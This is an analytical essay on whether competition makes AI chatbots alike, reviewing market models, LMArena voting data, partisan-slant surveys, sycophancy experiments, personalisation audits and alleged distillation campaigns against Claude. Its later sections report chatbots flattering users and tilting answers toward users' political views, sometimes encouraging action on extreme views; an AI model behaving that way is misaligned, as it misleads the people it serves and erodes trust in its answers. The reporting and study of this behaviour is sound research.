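These are simulations of markets that reward being different. They are good evidence that the theory's reasoning still holds when its assumptions are only roughly true, but much weaker evidence about real markets, because no customer paid for anything and no company changed a model.

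### From competing creators to competing providers

In Raghavan's theory, the tools are fixed, the creators who use them compete, and providers make no decisions. He writes in the abstract that competition in downstream markets "may drive diversification in AI model development", but he infers this from the theorems rather than proving it. Competition among creators can affect providers only if creators' demand for distinctive tools makes such tools profitable to build.

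If it does, a provider might develop an unusual visual or written style that most users would not choose. It might also pay more for exclusive data, which Raghavan expects to be especially valuable when rivals lack the same information. Exclusive data would reduce the overlap in training text, which is one of the main reasons models resemble one another.

But a provider can also meet the demand by making a single tool more varied. In Raghavan's theory, everyone could use the same perfectly ranked tool and still produce diverse work by spreading their choices over its many good answers. Outputs can therefore be varied even if all the providers' models are alike, or if there is only one provider.

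The effect also requires that users lose something when others get the same answer. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. A teacher's problems are usually just as useful when another teacher sets similar ones. But if some teachers publish their solutions online, students can copy the answers, so other teachers have a reason to set different problems.

For most questions about values, an answer is no less useful to one person because others get the same one. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a state should abolish the death penalty loses nothing when a neighbour gets the same reply. A newspaper columnist might, because readers have little use for two identical columns, but even the columnist may want a fresh argument more than a chatbot with different values. Raghavan's result is therefore a better reason to expect variety in style and ideas than in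 slant.

The way companies measure preferences could also hide demand for a distinctive chatbot. On LMArena, a public site for comparing models, people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Suppose 60% of people like a warm style, 40% like a dry one, and two of three equally capable chatbots are warm. The dry chatbot loses to each warm one by 60% to 40%. If people could choose among all three, it would win with 40%, because the two warm chatbots would get 30% each. Raghavan expects that a test with more than two options might produce such a reversal. A provider that trains its model to win paired comparisons could converge on the majority's taste even if appealing to a different taste would bring it more customers.

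### Platforms that choose from a shared pool

Wei and colleagues study a game in which platforms choose AI models for their users. Canva, for example, builds outside image models into its design software, so its customers don't have to choose one. Each platform in the game picks one model from a pool open to all of them. Users belong to groups with different tastes, and each model has a score for how well it suits each group.

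Everyone in a group goes to the platform whose model scores highest for that group. Platforms that tie share the group equally. A platform's payoff is the sum, over all groups, of:

(group's share of all users) × (platform's share of the group) × (model's score for the group)

User welfare is the average score that users get from the best platform available to them. Prices play no part.

The main example has two platforms and two groups of equal size. The platforms first choose between models 1 and 2, and model 3 arrives later.

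| Model | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

If one platform has model 1 and the other has model 2, group A goes to the first and group B to the second. The first platform's payoff is 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and the second's is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If both have model 2, they split both groups, and each gets half of the model's average score, 0.825 / 2 = 0.4125. The payoffs for the other combinations are calculated the same way.

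| Models on the two platforms | Payoff of the first | Payoff of the second | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.4125 | 0.4125 | 0.825 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.455 | 0.855 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

Before model 3 arrives, the platforms choose different models, and each would do worse by switching to the other's. The platform with model 1 would fall from 0.45 to 0.4125, and the platform with model 2 would fall from 0.40 to 0.3125. One platform keeps model 1, despite its much lower average score, because model 1 is better for group A.

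Once model 3 is available, the platform with model 1 can raise its payoff from 0.45 to 0.455 by switching to it. The other platform still has model 2 and earns 0.40 from group B. It can earn 0.42 by also adopting model 3, since it would lose half of group B but gain half of group A. Once both platforms have model 3, neither gains by switching back, because it would earn 0.40 with model 2 and nothing with model 1.

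Welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84. Group A gains 0.01, but group B loses 0.03 because no platform still offers model 2. If one platform had kept model 2 while the other adopted model 3, welfare would have risen to 0.855, so the decline comes from the second platform's decision to follow the first.

### What the example depends on

A small change in the scores would change the outcome. If model 2 scored more than 0.84 for group B, instead of 0.80, the second platform would earn more by keeping it, and the market would stay divided.

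The example also depends on users reacting to very small differences. Model 1 is only 0.05 better than model 2 for group A, yet the whole group chooses it. If less than about 92% of the group chose model 1, the platform offering it would earn more by switching to model 2. Both platforms would then have model 2 from the start, and the arrival of model 3 would raise welfare from 0.825 to 0.84.

Wei and colleagues also consider a softer rule, under which some users pick the lower-scoring platform. With the randomness they use to illustrate it, only 62% of group A would choose model 1 over model 2, so the result of their main example would reverse. If users seldom notice differences in chatbots' values, as seems likely, platforms have less reason to specialise in one group's values, but a new model is also less likely to eliminate useful existing variety.

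In some versions of the game, the platforms never settle on which models to offer. Wei and colleagues construct one with three groups and three models in which model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. Whichever two models the platforms have, the platform with the losing model gains by switching to the third. The platforms therefore keep cycling through the same models, which a researcher might mistake for a trend.

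### When one group is large enough to produce uniformity

A large group can lead every platform to the same model. Wei and colleagues offer a formula for how large it has to be. Suppose one model beats all others by at least L for the largest group, and its scores for everyone else differ from the other models' by at most G. They claim that all platforms will stay with this model if the largest group's share of users is at least:

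1 − 1 / (1 + 2G/L)

The paper's first example contradicts the formula. Model 2 leads model 1 by 0.45 for group B, and the two differ by 0.05 for group A, so the formula gives a threshold of 18%. Group B has 50% of users, yet a platform gains by leaving model 2 for model 1. The formula fails because it counts only the difference in quality as the gain from leaving. A platform that leaves also gets the whole minority group, which it previously had to share.

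The correct condition follows from the payoffs. When N platforms all have the same model, each earns 1/N of that model's average score. They stay together only if no other model would win groups worth more than this to a platform that left. With models 1 and 2, the share of users that group B needs for all platforms to stay with model 2 is:

| Number of platforms | Smallest share for group B |
|---|---|
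| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 82% |

Uniformity becomes harder to sustain as platforms multiply, because each gets a smaller share of the common market and an unserved minority becomes more attractive to serve. The pop stations in the radio example face the same choice between splitting the main audience and serving a neglected one. Wei and colleagues' formula, however, doesn't include the number of platforms.

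The table implies that about a fifth of users could be enough to attract one of five equal chatbot competitors, but only if those users choose their chatbot for the trait in question.

### Simulations with real AI models

Wei and colleagues also simulated three platforms choosing among five versions of an image generator. They tried six mixes of users. In three mixes all the platforms chose the same version, in two they split between two versions, and in one each platform chose a different version.

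A similar simulation used published test scores for four open-weight coding models. All three platforms chose Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct under one mix of users but split between two models under the other two mixes. The researchers invented the user groups in both simulations, so the results show that the mix of tastes matters, but not which outcome is more common in practice.

Their main diversity index measures how evenly users spread across platforms, so three platforms with equal numbers of users count as perfectly diverse even if they all use the same model. The number of different models in use is a better guide to whether users have a real choice.

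Wei and colleagues also claim that an extra platform can reduce welfare, but their numerical example does not support this. Recalculated from the scores they list, welfare rises from about 0.20 with two platforms to an average of about 0.21 with three. Welfare also rose in their image simulation as they added platforms. They make a sound case that a new model can reduce variety and welfare, but their evidence that a new competitor can do so is weak.

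In a final experiment, they acted as a provider that wants platforms to adopt its new model, and trained an image generator partly on how well it would win users from existing models. It displaced the best of them and raised welfare, but it also produced a narrower range of images. Here a provider does respond to its rivals, but the rivals' models stay fixed.

### Why the two theories reach different results

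| Premise | Raghavan | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Creators who use AI tools | Platforms that offer AI models to users |
| What they choose | A tool and how widely to vary its output | One model from a shared pool |
| Who trains the models | Nobody, because the tools are fixed | Nobody in the main game |
| What audiences or users want | Different outputs, with no substitutes | The best model on offer for their group |
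| Cost of being the same | Each duplicate earns less | Platforms share the same users |
| Price of the AI | None | None |
| Effect of more competitors | More variety | Usually a stronger reason to serve minorities, but no general rule |
| Effect of a new model or tool | It can win users by filling a niche | It can fill a niche or draw everyone to itself |

In both theories, competitors earn less when they duplicate one another. The results differ mainly because the theories make different assumptions about people who cannot get what they want. In Raghavan's main theory, each output has its own demand. If nobody produces an output, its demand goes unmet, so the next creator has a strong reason to produce it. In Wei and colleagues' game, users accept a second-best model if nothing better is available. A platform can therefore drop group B's favourite model and still keep half of group B.

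Now suppose group B would rather go without AI than accept a score below 0.80. Model 3 would then attract only group A, and two platforms that both offered it would earn 0.2275 each. A platform that offered model 2 instead would earn 0.40, so the platforms would stay different. Hotelling's two firms also stay apart when dissatisfied users can leave. The predictions of both the old and the new theories therefore depend on how many people would give up chatbots over a disagreement about values, which is unknown.

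According to Raghavan's abstract and theorems, competition increases diversity. Wei and colleagues instead write that he found competitive pressure often reduces diversity, and that stronger competition partly offsets this effect. The misunderstanding may come from his separate result that competitors are still less diverse than would be best for everyone, which doesn't mean that competition makes them more alike.

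A third theory predicts convergence more directly, but largely assumes it. *AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that better AI makes products seem more alike and originality more expensive. It also calculates the distance between two firms as if both moved together, instead of each choosing its own position.

Wei and colleagues' game fits businesses that license AI models better than it fits OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which train their own. When two platforms adopt model 3, the models don't change, and models 1 and 2 still exist. The game could describe chatbot providers if each could use post-training to imitate the behaviour of any rival's chatbot, because choosing a model from the pool would then mean choosing how its own chatbot answers.

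On political questions, answers that present both sides could be the equivalent of model 3, because people in both parties gave high ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. If one provider switched to such answers and kept most of its liberal users while gaining conservatives, its rivals would have a reason to copy it. Users who preferred a chatbot that argued firmly for their side would then lose that option, much as group B loses model 2.

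## What users choose, and products that adapt to each user

Competition can shape chatbots' values only if users notice those values and care enough to choose a chatbot based on them. Researchers have much better evidence about which styles users prefer than about which values they prefer.

### Blind votes on single answers

LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, provides the most detailed data on users' tastes. A user types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it. The user then votes for one answer, declares a tie or rejects both, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. Because the models are chosen at random, a model can't do well simply by attracting easy questions or loyal fans. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, analyses votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025.

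Caoui used about 85,000 of these comparisons to estimate what an answer is worth to a user. In simplified notation:

U = a·S + b·M + q + e

S is the style of the answer, including its length, formatting, readability and tone. M is the model's ability, measured mainly by its scores on standard tests. The term q covers anything else users in general like about the model, and e is chance. The weights a and b can differ between users and between prompts.

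Users largely agreed about ability, which makes it a vertical trait in these data, and disagreed about style, which makes it a horizontal one. If each taste follows a bell curve, as Caoui assumes, his estimates imply that practically everyone prefers answers from models with higher test scores. But for an average prompt, about 40% of users would mark an answer down for containing a table, 45% for an upbeat tone and 47% for emojis. These percentages are rough. The data contain only about 1.5 votes per user or session, so Caoui could seldom observe the same person choosing many times and had to infer the spread of tastes from statistical patterns.

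Users' preferences also varied with the task. Users liked complex wording in maths and coding but mostly disliked it in practical advice. Models with higher coding scores did better on coding prompts but worse on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information. A provider that concentrates on code may therefore appeal less to users for other tasks, which leaves room for rivals to specialise.

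The providers' models differed in style. Google's and xAI's models wrote the longest answers, and Anthropic's wrote short ones. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in 30–40% of their answers, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. OpenAI's newer models wrote answers that were easier to read than those of its older models, while Anthropic's newer models wrote answers that were harder to read than those of its older ones. Caoui suggests the two companies may be aiming at different customers, but he doesn't test this.

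Across the market, the average answer went from 6 pieces of bold text to 18 between the two periods, and the share of answers with an upbeat tone rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI's rivals also rapidly closed the gap on intelligence tests. So providers became more alike in ability while at least two of them moved apart in readability.

Caoui also estimated how much users gained from a year of new models. He calculated consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, for the models available in July 2024 and in July 2025. He then repeated the 2025 calculation as if every model still wrote in the average style of 2024, and attributed the remaining gain to intelligence. He did this for users who pick the best model for every prompt and for users who stay with one provider.

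| Task | Share of gain from intelligence, best model for each prompt | Share of gain from intelligence, one provider for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71% | 68% |
| Maths | 68% | 66% |
| Writing | 65% | 62% |
| Seeking information | 60% | 57% |
| Casual conversation | 57% | 54% |
| Practical guidance | 56% | 53% |
| All tasks | 61% | 58% |

Style accounts for the rest, almost half of the gain in practical guidance. Some of that share may be due to intelligence, because Caoui counts length as style and a longer answer can also be more complete.

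His headline figures for the total gain, 38% for users who switch freely and 54% for users with one provider, need more caution. The gains are nearly equal in the model's units, 1.75 and 1.83. The percentages differ mainly because users with one provider start from a lower level.

### What the votes leave out

Caoui's formula doesn't measure political slant, moral advice or refusals. If users in general disliked a model's values, the dislike would end up in q. If liberals liked the values and conservatives disliked them, the two reactions would partly cancel, and the formula would treat what was left as chance. Caoui's finding that tastes differ mainly over style is therefore based on comparing style with ability, and doesn't show whether tastes differ more over style or over values.

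Blind voting also hides much of what could reveal a model's values. The average conversation on LMArena had 1.3 turns, but a consistent lean may become visible only over many answers. Voters can't act on objections to a company's owner or its military contracts, because the site conceals the names. The voters are also unusual in that many are researchers, engineers and early adopters, and they can try a rival model for free.

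The estimates also cover only people who already use chatbots, so they cannot measure how many would stop using chatbots over a disagreement about values.

The votes may still affect how companies train their models. Companies cite LMArena rankings in their announcements, and Caoui thinks they probably respond to voters' tastes. If so, this part of the competition rewards ability, length, formatting and tone much more directly than it rewards any set of values.

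### What makes people switch

People can prefer a style without being willing to pay for it. This matters because the two firms in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model keep their products different only if customers will pay more for a closer match. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 Americans to rate anonymous answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and then to bid up to $15 for access to the model they preferred. They could tell the answers apart and had consistent style preferences, but an extra point of perceived beauty went with a bid only 52 cents higher, which Karim could not distinguish from zero.

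The sample was small, and Karim did not carry out the purchases, so the participants had little reason to bid carefully. Users might still pay a modest premium for style. The prompts concerned an economics lesson, an email to a manager and a holiday, so the bids don't measure any premium for values.

Research by Demirer and colleagues, cited by Caoui, found that most firms direct the vast majority of their use to a single model and that few keep using several. Most individuals also have only one chatbot app, so they seldom see how another provider's model would have answered.

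OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched the more capable GPT-5 in 2025, but brought it back after users objected. Caoui attributes the reversal to users' lasting preference for GPT-4o's style. The episode is good evidence that a provider will respond to its users' complaints, but it doesn't show that many of them moved to a rival.

GPT-4o's admirers may also have been a minority. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people talk to GPT-4o or the later GPT-5.2 without telling them which. Participants rated GPT-5.2 more useful by an average of 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and those who used it were between 5 and 6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. But the conversations were short and about set tasks, and someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year might have judged it differently.

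Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 gave the public an unusually clear reason to choose a chatbot by its maker's values. Claude's rise in the American App Store may mean that some people did. But download charts count new installations, and people who install Claude may keep using ChatGPT. To measure switching, a researcher would need to follow the same users before and after the dispute.

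People switch models when they can't get the one they want. *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026), describes widespread adoption of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol while Anthropic's Fable was temporarily unavailable. When O'Reilly reached his Fable usage limit partway through a project, he gave the files to Sol, which continued from the same point. His experience suggests that switching is easy for a well-documented task, at least for a technically skilled user. If few such users switch over values, the effort of switching is probably not the main reason.

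### Political slant placed in front of users

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who ran the survey in *AI's Political Architecture*, tested whether people notice slant when they read models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans assessed the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants compared anonymous answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations in all.

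On 18 of the 30 questions, participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, although Republicans thought it was stronger. Participants rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, and xAI's the second most. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

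The order changed within months. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had become the most left-leaning. Gemini was the only major model that participants did not place noticeably to the left. But the models still differed on some issues, such as the death penalty, where participants judged an answer from Alibaba's model quite left-leaning, one from Gemini neutral and one from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning.

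The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers expressed more uncertainty and included arguments on both sides. Participants found them less slanted and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more likely to say they would consider using the model. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

A provider could add such an instruction to its system prompt with almost no effort. If these ratings predicted which chatbot people choose, competition should have quickly pushed every provider towards neutral answers, but by mid-2025 it had not. In the first round, OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least, yet OpenAI led the market and Google was behind. ChatGPT's early start explains much of OpenAI's lead, but slant evidently did not stop OpenAI from staying ahead.

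The ratings probably overstate how much slant matters in everyday use, because the researchers showed participants competing answers side by side and asked them to look for slant. A person at home sees one answer and may not be thinking about slant. In another survey, Hall and his co-authors estimated that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics, so most Americans may seldom see a chatbot's answers on political topics.

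Providers can't rely entirely on users' perceptions, either. Hall told Harrison that an answer can seem neutral without being correct, and that people may hear a plain statement of fact as bias. A provider that trained its model only to seem neutral could make it evasive on questions where the evidence is clear.

Hall suggested that companies might instead offer several models with different politics. Users would then have a choice, and no company would seem to impose its values on everyone. But he also asked whether it would be good for people to have an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

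### How much flattery users want

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. If nearly all users rewarded it, every provider would have the same incentive to make its chatbot sycophantic, and competition would make chatbots alike in this respect.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the demand for sycophancy in March 2026 with 1,510 American participants. Each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest a sum, or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

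The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. In an average conversation, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The added instruction increased this to 77% and made the chatbot more flattering.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They also chose to keep it 1.5 percentage points less often (the average was about 65%), though that difference could be due to chance.

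Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of sycophancy that users like best. Their experiment cannot establish this because it did not include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. The results are evidence against strong demand for more sycophancy, but users might prefer less than they get now.

Other research suggests that people do like some kinds of agreement. Hall, in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, cites evidence that users prefer personalised chatbots that share their political views, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased users' trust. In Caoui's data, voters slightly preferred upbeat answers to neutral ones and clearly disliked negative ones. An upbeat answer might begin by calling the question insightful.

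These findings are compatible if people enjoy some agreement but lose patience when it becomes obvious or unhelpful. The subject probably matters too. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants according to their decisions, so bad advice could cost them money, whereas someone who gets a flattering answer about immigration loses nothing immediately.

People favoured neutral answers when they gave considered judgements in Hall's survey, but he suggests they may respond differently to a chatbot that adapts to them. A company that studies ratings might then make its model more balanced, while one that studies how often people return might make its model more agreeable. Two companies competing for the same users could therefore give their models different values because they measure success differently.

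To compare providers, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Some early models were less sycophantic, but after them the average hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. The providers' models are therefore all sycophantic, but a flat average does not show whether the differences between providers shrank. Training on human ratings could also have made them all sycophantic without competition.

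Sycophantic answers did not entrench people's views in this experiment. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of participants who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected conversations with a sycophantic chatbot to push people apart. The likeliest explanation for why they didn't is that even a sycophantic chatbot mentioned things users had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that the results might differ for politics and conflicts between groups, where people's identities are at stake.

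Their participants were also less keen to consult a chatbot on moral decisions than on other decisions, and keener when there was a correct answer. If that holds outside the experiment, people prefer to use chatbots for tasks that reveal less about the chatbots' values.

### One policy, different answers

Personalisation means adjusting a model's answers to fit known or inferred information about each user. It can make providers more alike while increasing the differences between the answers their users receive.

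Suppose provider A's model has a default position of −3 on the left–right scale and provider B's has a default of −1. Both adopt the same rule, under which an answer is a weighted average of the model's default and the user's own position:

answer = (1 − w) × default + w × user's position

The weight w is the strength of personalisation. One user is a liberal at −4 and another a conservative at 4.

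| Weight w | A's answers to the liberal and the conservative | B's answers to the liberal and the conservative | Gap between providers for the same user | Gap between users of the same provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 and −3 | −1 and −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −3.5 and 0.5 | −2.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −3.9 and 3.3 | −3.7 and 3.5 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

As w rises, the answers a person gets depend more on the person and less on the chatbot. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, serving readers at opposite extremes takes two newspapers, but here each chatbot serves both, so the conservative would hardly notice switching from A to B.

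A researcher would miss this divergence if both chatbots classified them as a moderate at 0. When w is 0.9, A would answer at −0.3 and B at −0.1.

*AI Pandering* (2026), which had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, audited ChatGPT and Grok for this kind of adaptation. It used language models to play people with different political outlooks. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots over several turns, without stating their ideology.

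The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to users with different outlooks and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The adaptation appeared early in conversations and was strongest for users with extreme views. Some answers encouraged real-world action in line with those views.

OpenAI and xAI present their products very differently, yet both models behaved this way. A person who picked Grok to escape ChatGPT's politics might have received similar accommodation from either. But two chatbots are a small sample of the market, and a test at one point in time can't show that competition led either company to adopt the behaviour. The audit also doesn't establish that the companies intended it. A model trained on people's approval could develop the behaviour without anyone intending it to.

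Artificial users may also express their politics more consistently than real people, who change the subject and contradict themselves. The researchers tried to address this by checking a collection of real conversations for a related pattern, in which the chatbot adopts the user's framing.

The result also complicates the finding that people prefer unslanted answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants judged answers that the models had written without information about the reader. A chatbot that adapts to each reader might seem fair to both a liberal and a conservative while telling them different things, because neither would see the other's answer.

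### When the adviser wants the user to be pleased

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers a theory of why such adaptation occurs and whom it misleads. In the model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects the user's interests. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

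As an invented example, simpler than their model, suppose a policy's true benefit is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the user hopes it is 10. The chatbot reports the average of the two, 7, and its loose wording makes the report uncertain by 1 point in either direction.

A trusting user wrongly concludes that the benefit is between 6 and 8. A sophisticated user who knows the rule can work backwards to conclude that it is between 2 and 6. This range contains the truth, but the user still learns less than if the chatbot had reported the actual benefit in equally vague words, which would have narrowed the range to between 3 and 5. The range is wider because the report changes only half as much as the benefit does.

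Egorov and Sonin reach the same two conclusions more generally. Sophisticated people filter out the predictable political part of the advice but still lose information. People who underestimate how much the AI adjusts its advice to please them mistake its agreement for evidence, and their factual beliefs become more polarised. Better-informed people get less slanted and more informative advice, so a chatbot could be most misleading to those who know least about a subject.

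The model also separates what people want to be true from what they already think is true. Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when the two differ and is milder when they agree, as in an echo chamber. For example, someone may want a higher minimum wage to be harmless but suspect that it reduces employment. A chatbot that encourages the hope can move this person's beliefs a long way, but it has less room to move the beliefs of someone who already thought the increase was harmless.

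Researchers could use this distinction to test real chatbots. They could compare a chatbot's answers to users with the same beliefs but different wishes, then to users with the same wishes but different beliefs. Egorov and Sonin show that the pattern of answers can reveal how strongly the chatbot responds to the facts, even though researchers cannot change the facts.

Their model has only one adviser, so it does not predict how competition would affect the tilt. The effect depends largely on whether users can recognise the tilt. Sophisticated users would have a reason to move to a more candid chatbot, but trusting users would mistake its less welcome answers for worse advice.

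### Context that keeps users in place

A chatbot needs information about its user to adapt to them, and the more it collects, the harder it can be to replace. O'Reilly argues that this context is becoming a form of lock-in. Every session adds to the chatbot's memory of his work, and he gets better at writing prompts for it.

He tried to turn some of this shared work into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that colleagues could run. To his surprise, it worked better with his own context than with anyone else's. He had not moved many of his tasks from his personal Claude account to his company's, because he had yet to work out how to bring the necessary context along. This is one heavy user's experience, but it shows that switching can be hard even within a single provider's service, where the model stays the same.

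His easy move from Fable to Sol fits the argument, because he had kept a written description of the project, with all its data, in files that another model could read. He had no such record of his wider working relationship with Claude.

Lock-in would weaken competition over values in particular. Suppose a user would gain the equivalent of $2 a month from switching to a rival whose values suit them better, but rebuilding the lost context would take $50 worth of effort. The user would need 25 months to make up for that effort, and by then both models would probably have changed. A large gain in ability could still justify switching. Providers would compete over values mainly for new users, who have no context to lose but also know least about how each chatbot behaves.

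O'Reilly's remedy is a common standard that would let people carry their memory and context to any model. This would make it easier to leave a provider over its values, but it would also give the next provider all the information it needs to tell the user the same things the last one did.

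## How traits pass from one developer's model to another's

Models can also come to share a trait without any company deciding to match its rivals. Developers train their models on overlapping text and on the outputs of one another's models, use those models as judges, and tune for the same rankings. Competition drives some of this, but part of it would happen even if nobody sold chatbots.

### What copying does to a gap

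Suppose two developers' models score 0 and 10 on some trait (the numbers are invented). For each new generation, both developers take 80% of the training signal from their own previous model and 20% from their rival's. The first model moves to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the second to 8, so the gap falls from 10 to 6. After another generation, the models are at 3.2 and 6.8, a gap of 3.6, and both continue to approach 5.

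Now suppose only the second developer copies. Its model moves to 8, then to 6.4, and ends up close to 0, while the first model never moves. The gap closes more slowly, but the first developer's bias spreads to its rival undiluted. Predicting whose values would spread therefore requires knowing who copies whom as well as how much.

### Text from the web

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) partly tests whether shared web text makes models alike. The researchers used three models that had only been pre-trained: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3, and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. A model at this stage can only continue a text, so they wrote an opening in the voice of a cheerful assistant and let the model finish a metaphor. They collected 100 metaphors per topic from each model. The table gives the most common comparison and the share of metaphors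 that used it.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

All three models favoured the same metaphor for doubt and language, and closely related ones for hope. Competition is an unlikely cause, since the non-profit's model behaved much like the other two. But Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pre-training text, and in a preliminary check, how often a phrase appeared in that text was not enough to predict which metaphors would dominate. The study also measured metaphors, which are very different from values.

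The same researchers tested whether later training can implant an answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, it accounted for 48% to 92% of the answers, compared with 1% to 12% when it used the sixth most common comparison. The model never adopted a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example. The researchers had to repeat an implausible metaphor for time five to seven times before the model adopted it.

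So the 20% figure in the worked example is too simple. Training a model on a rival's outputs may strengthen its existing leanings easily but create new ones only with difficulty. However, companies fine-tune on far more examples than this experiment used, and could presumably instill almost any leaning by repeating it often enough.

People post chatbots' answers on the web, and developers collect those pages and train new models on them. Even if no company intends it, this would spread the traits of whichever models produce the most published text, probably those with the most users. The process doesn't depend on competition, since it would also happen in a market with one provider.

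There is little evidence that this transfer has already made rival models alike. Qwen3 converged on stock metaphors with less prompting than the other two models, and Fortier and colleagues speculate that its pre-training data may have contained more assistant-like text. They also cite research in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text lost their rarer answers and became more uniform.

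### Distillation

To distil another model, a developer writes prompts that require the skill it wants. It sends these to the other model, called the teacher, collects the answers and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece. A student that learns well picks up the teacher's habits and shows them about as often as they occur in those answers. If the teacher opens 30% of them with a compliment, the student will open about 30% of its own that way, unless the developer filters the compliments out.

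The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts, and train the student to get high marks. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of a model's reasoning the most valuable material, because they contain the steps as well as the result.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but disputes arise when they distil a competitor's. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this after the release of R1 in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter of 12 February 2026 to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In it, OpenAI alleged that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting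 models' reasoning and were also generating and cleaning synthetic data and training on preferences between answers.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives the breakdown.

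| Company | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, censorship-safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The alleged scale has grown since. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a September announcement, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which alleges that six named companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.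 Moonshot AI allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

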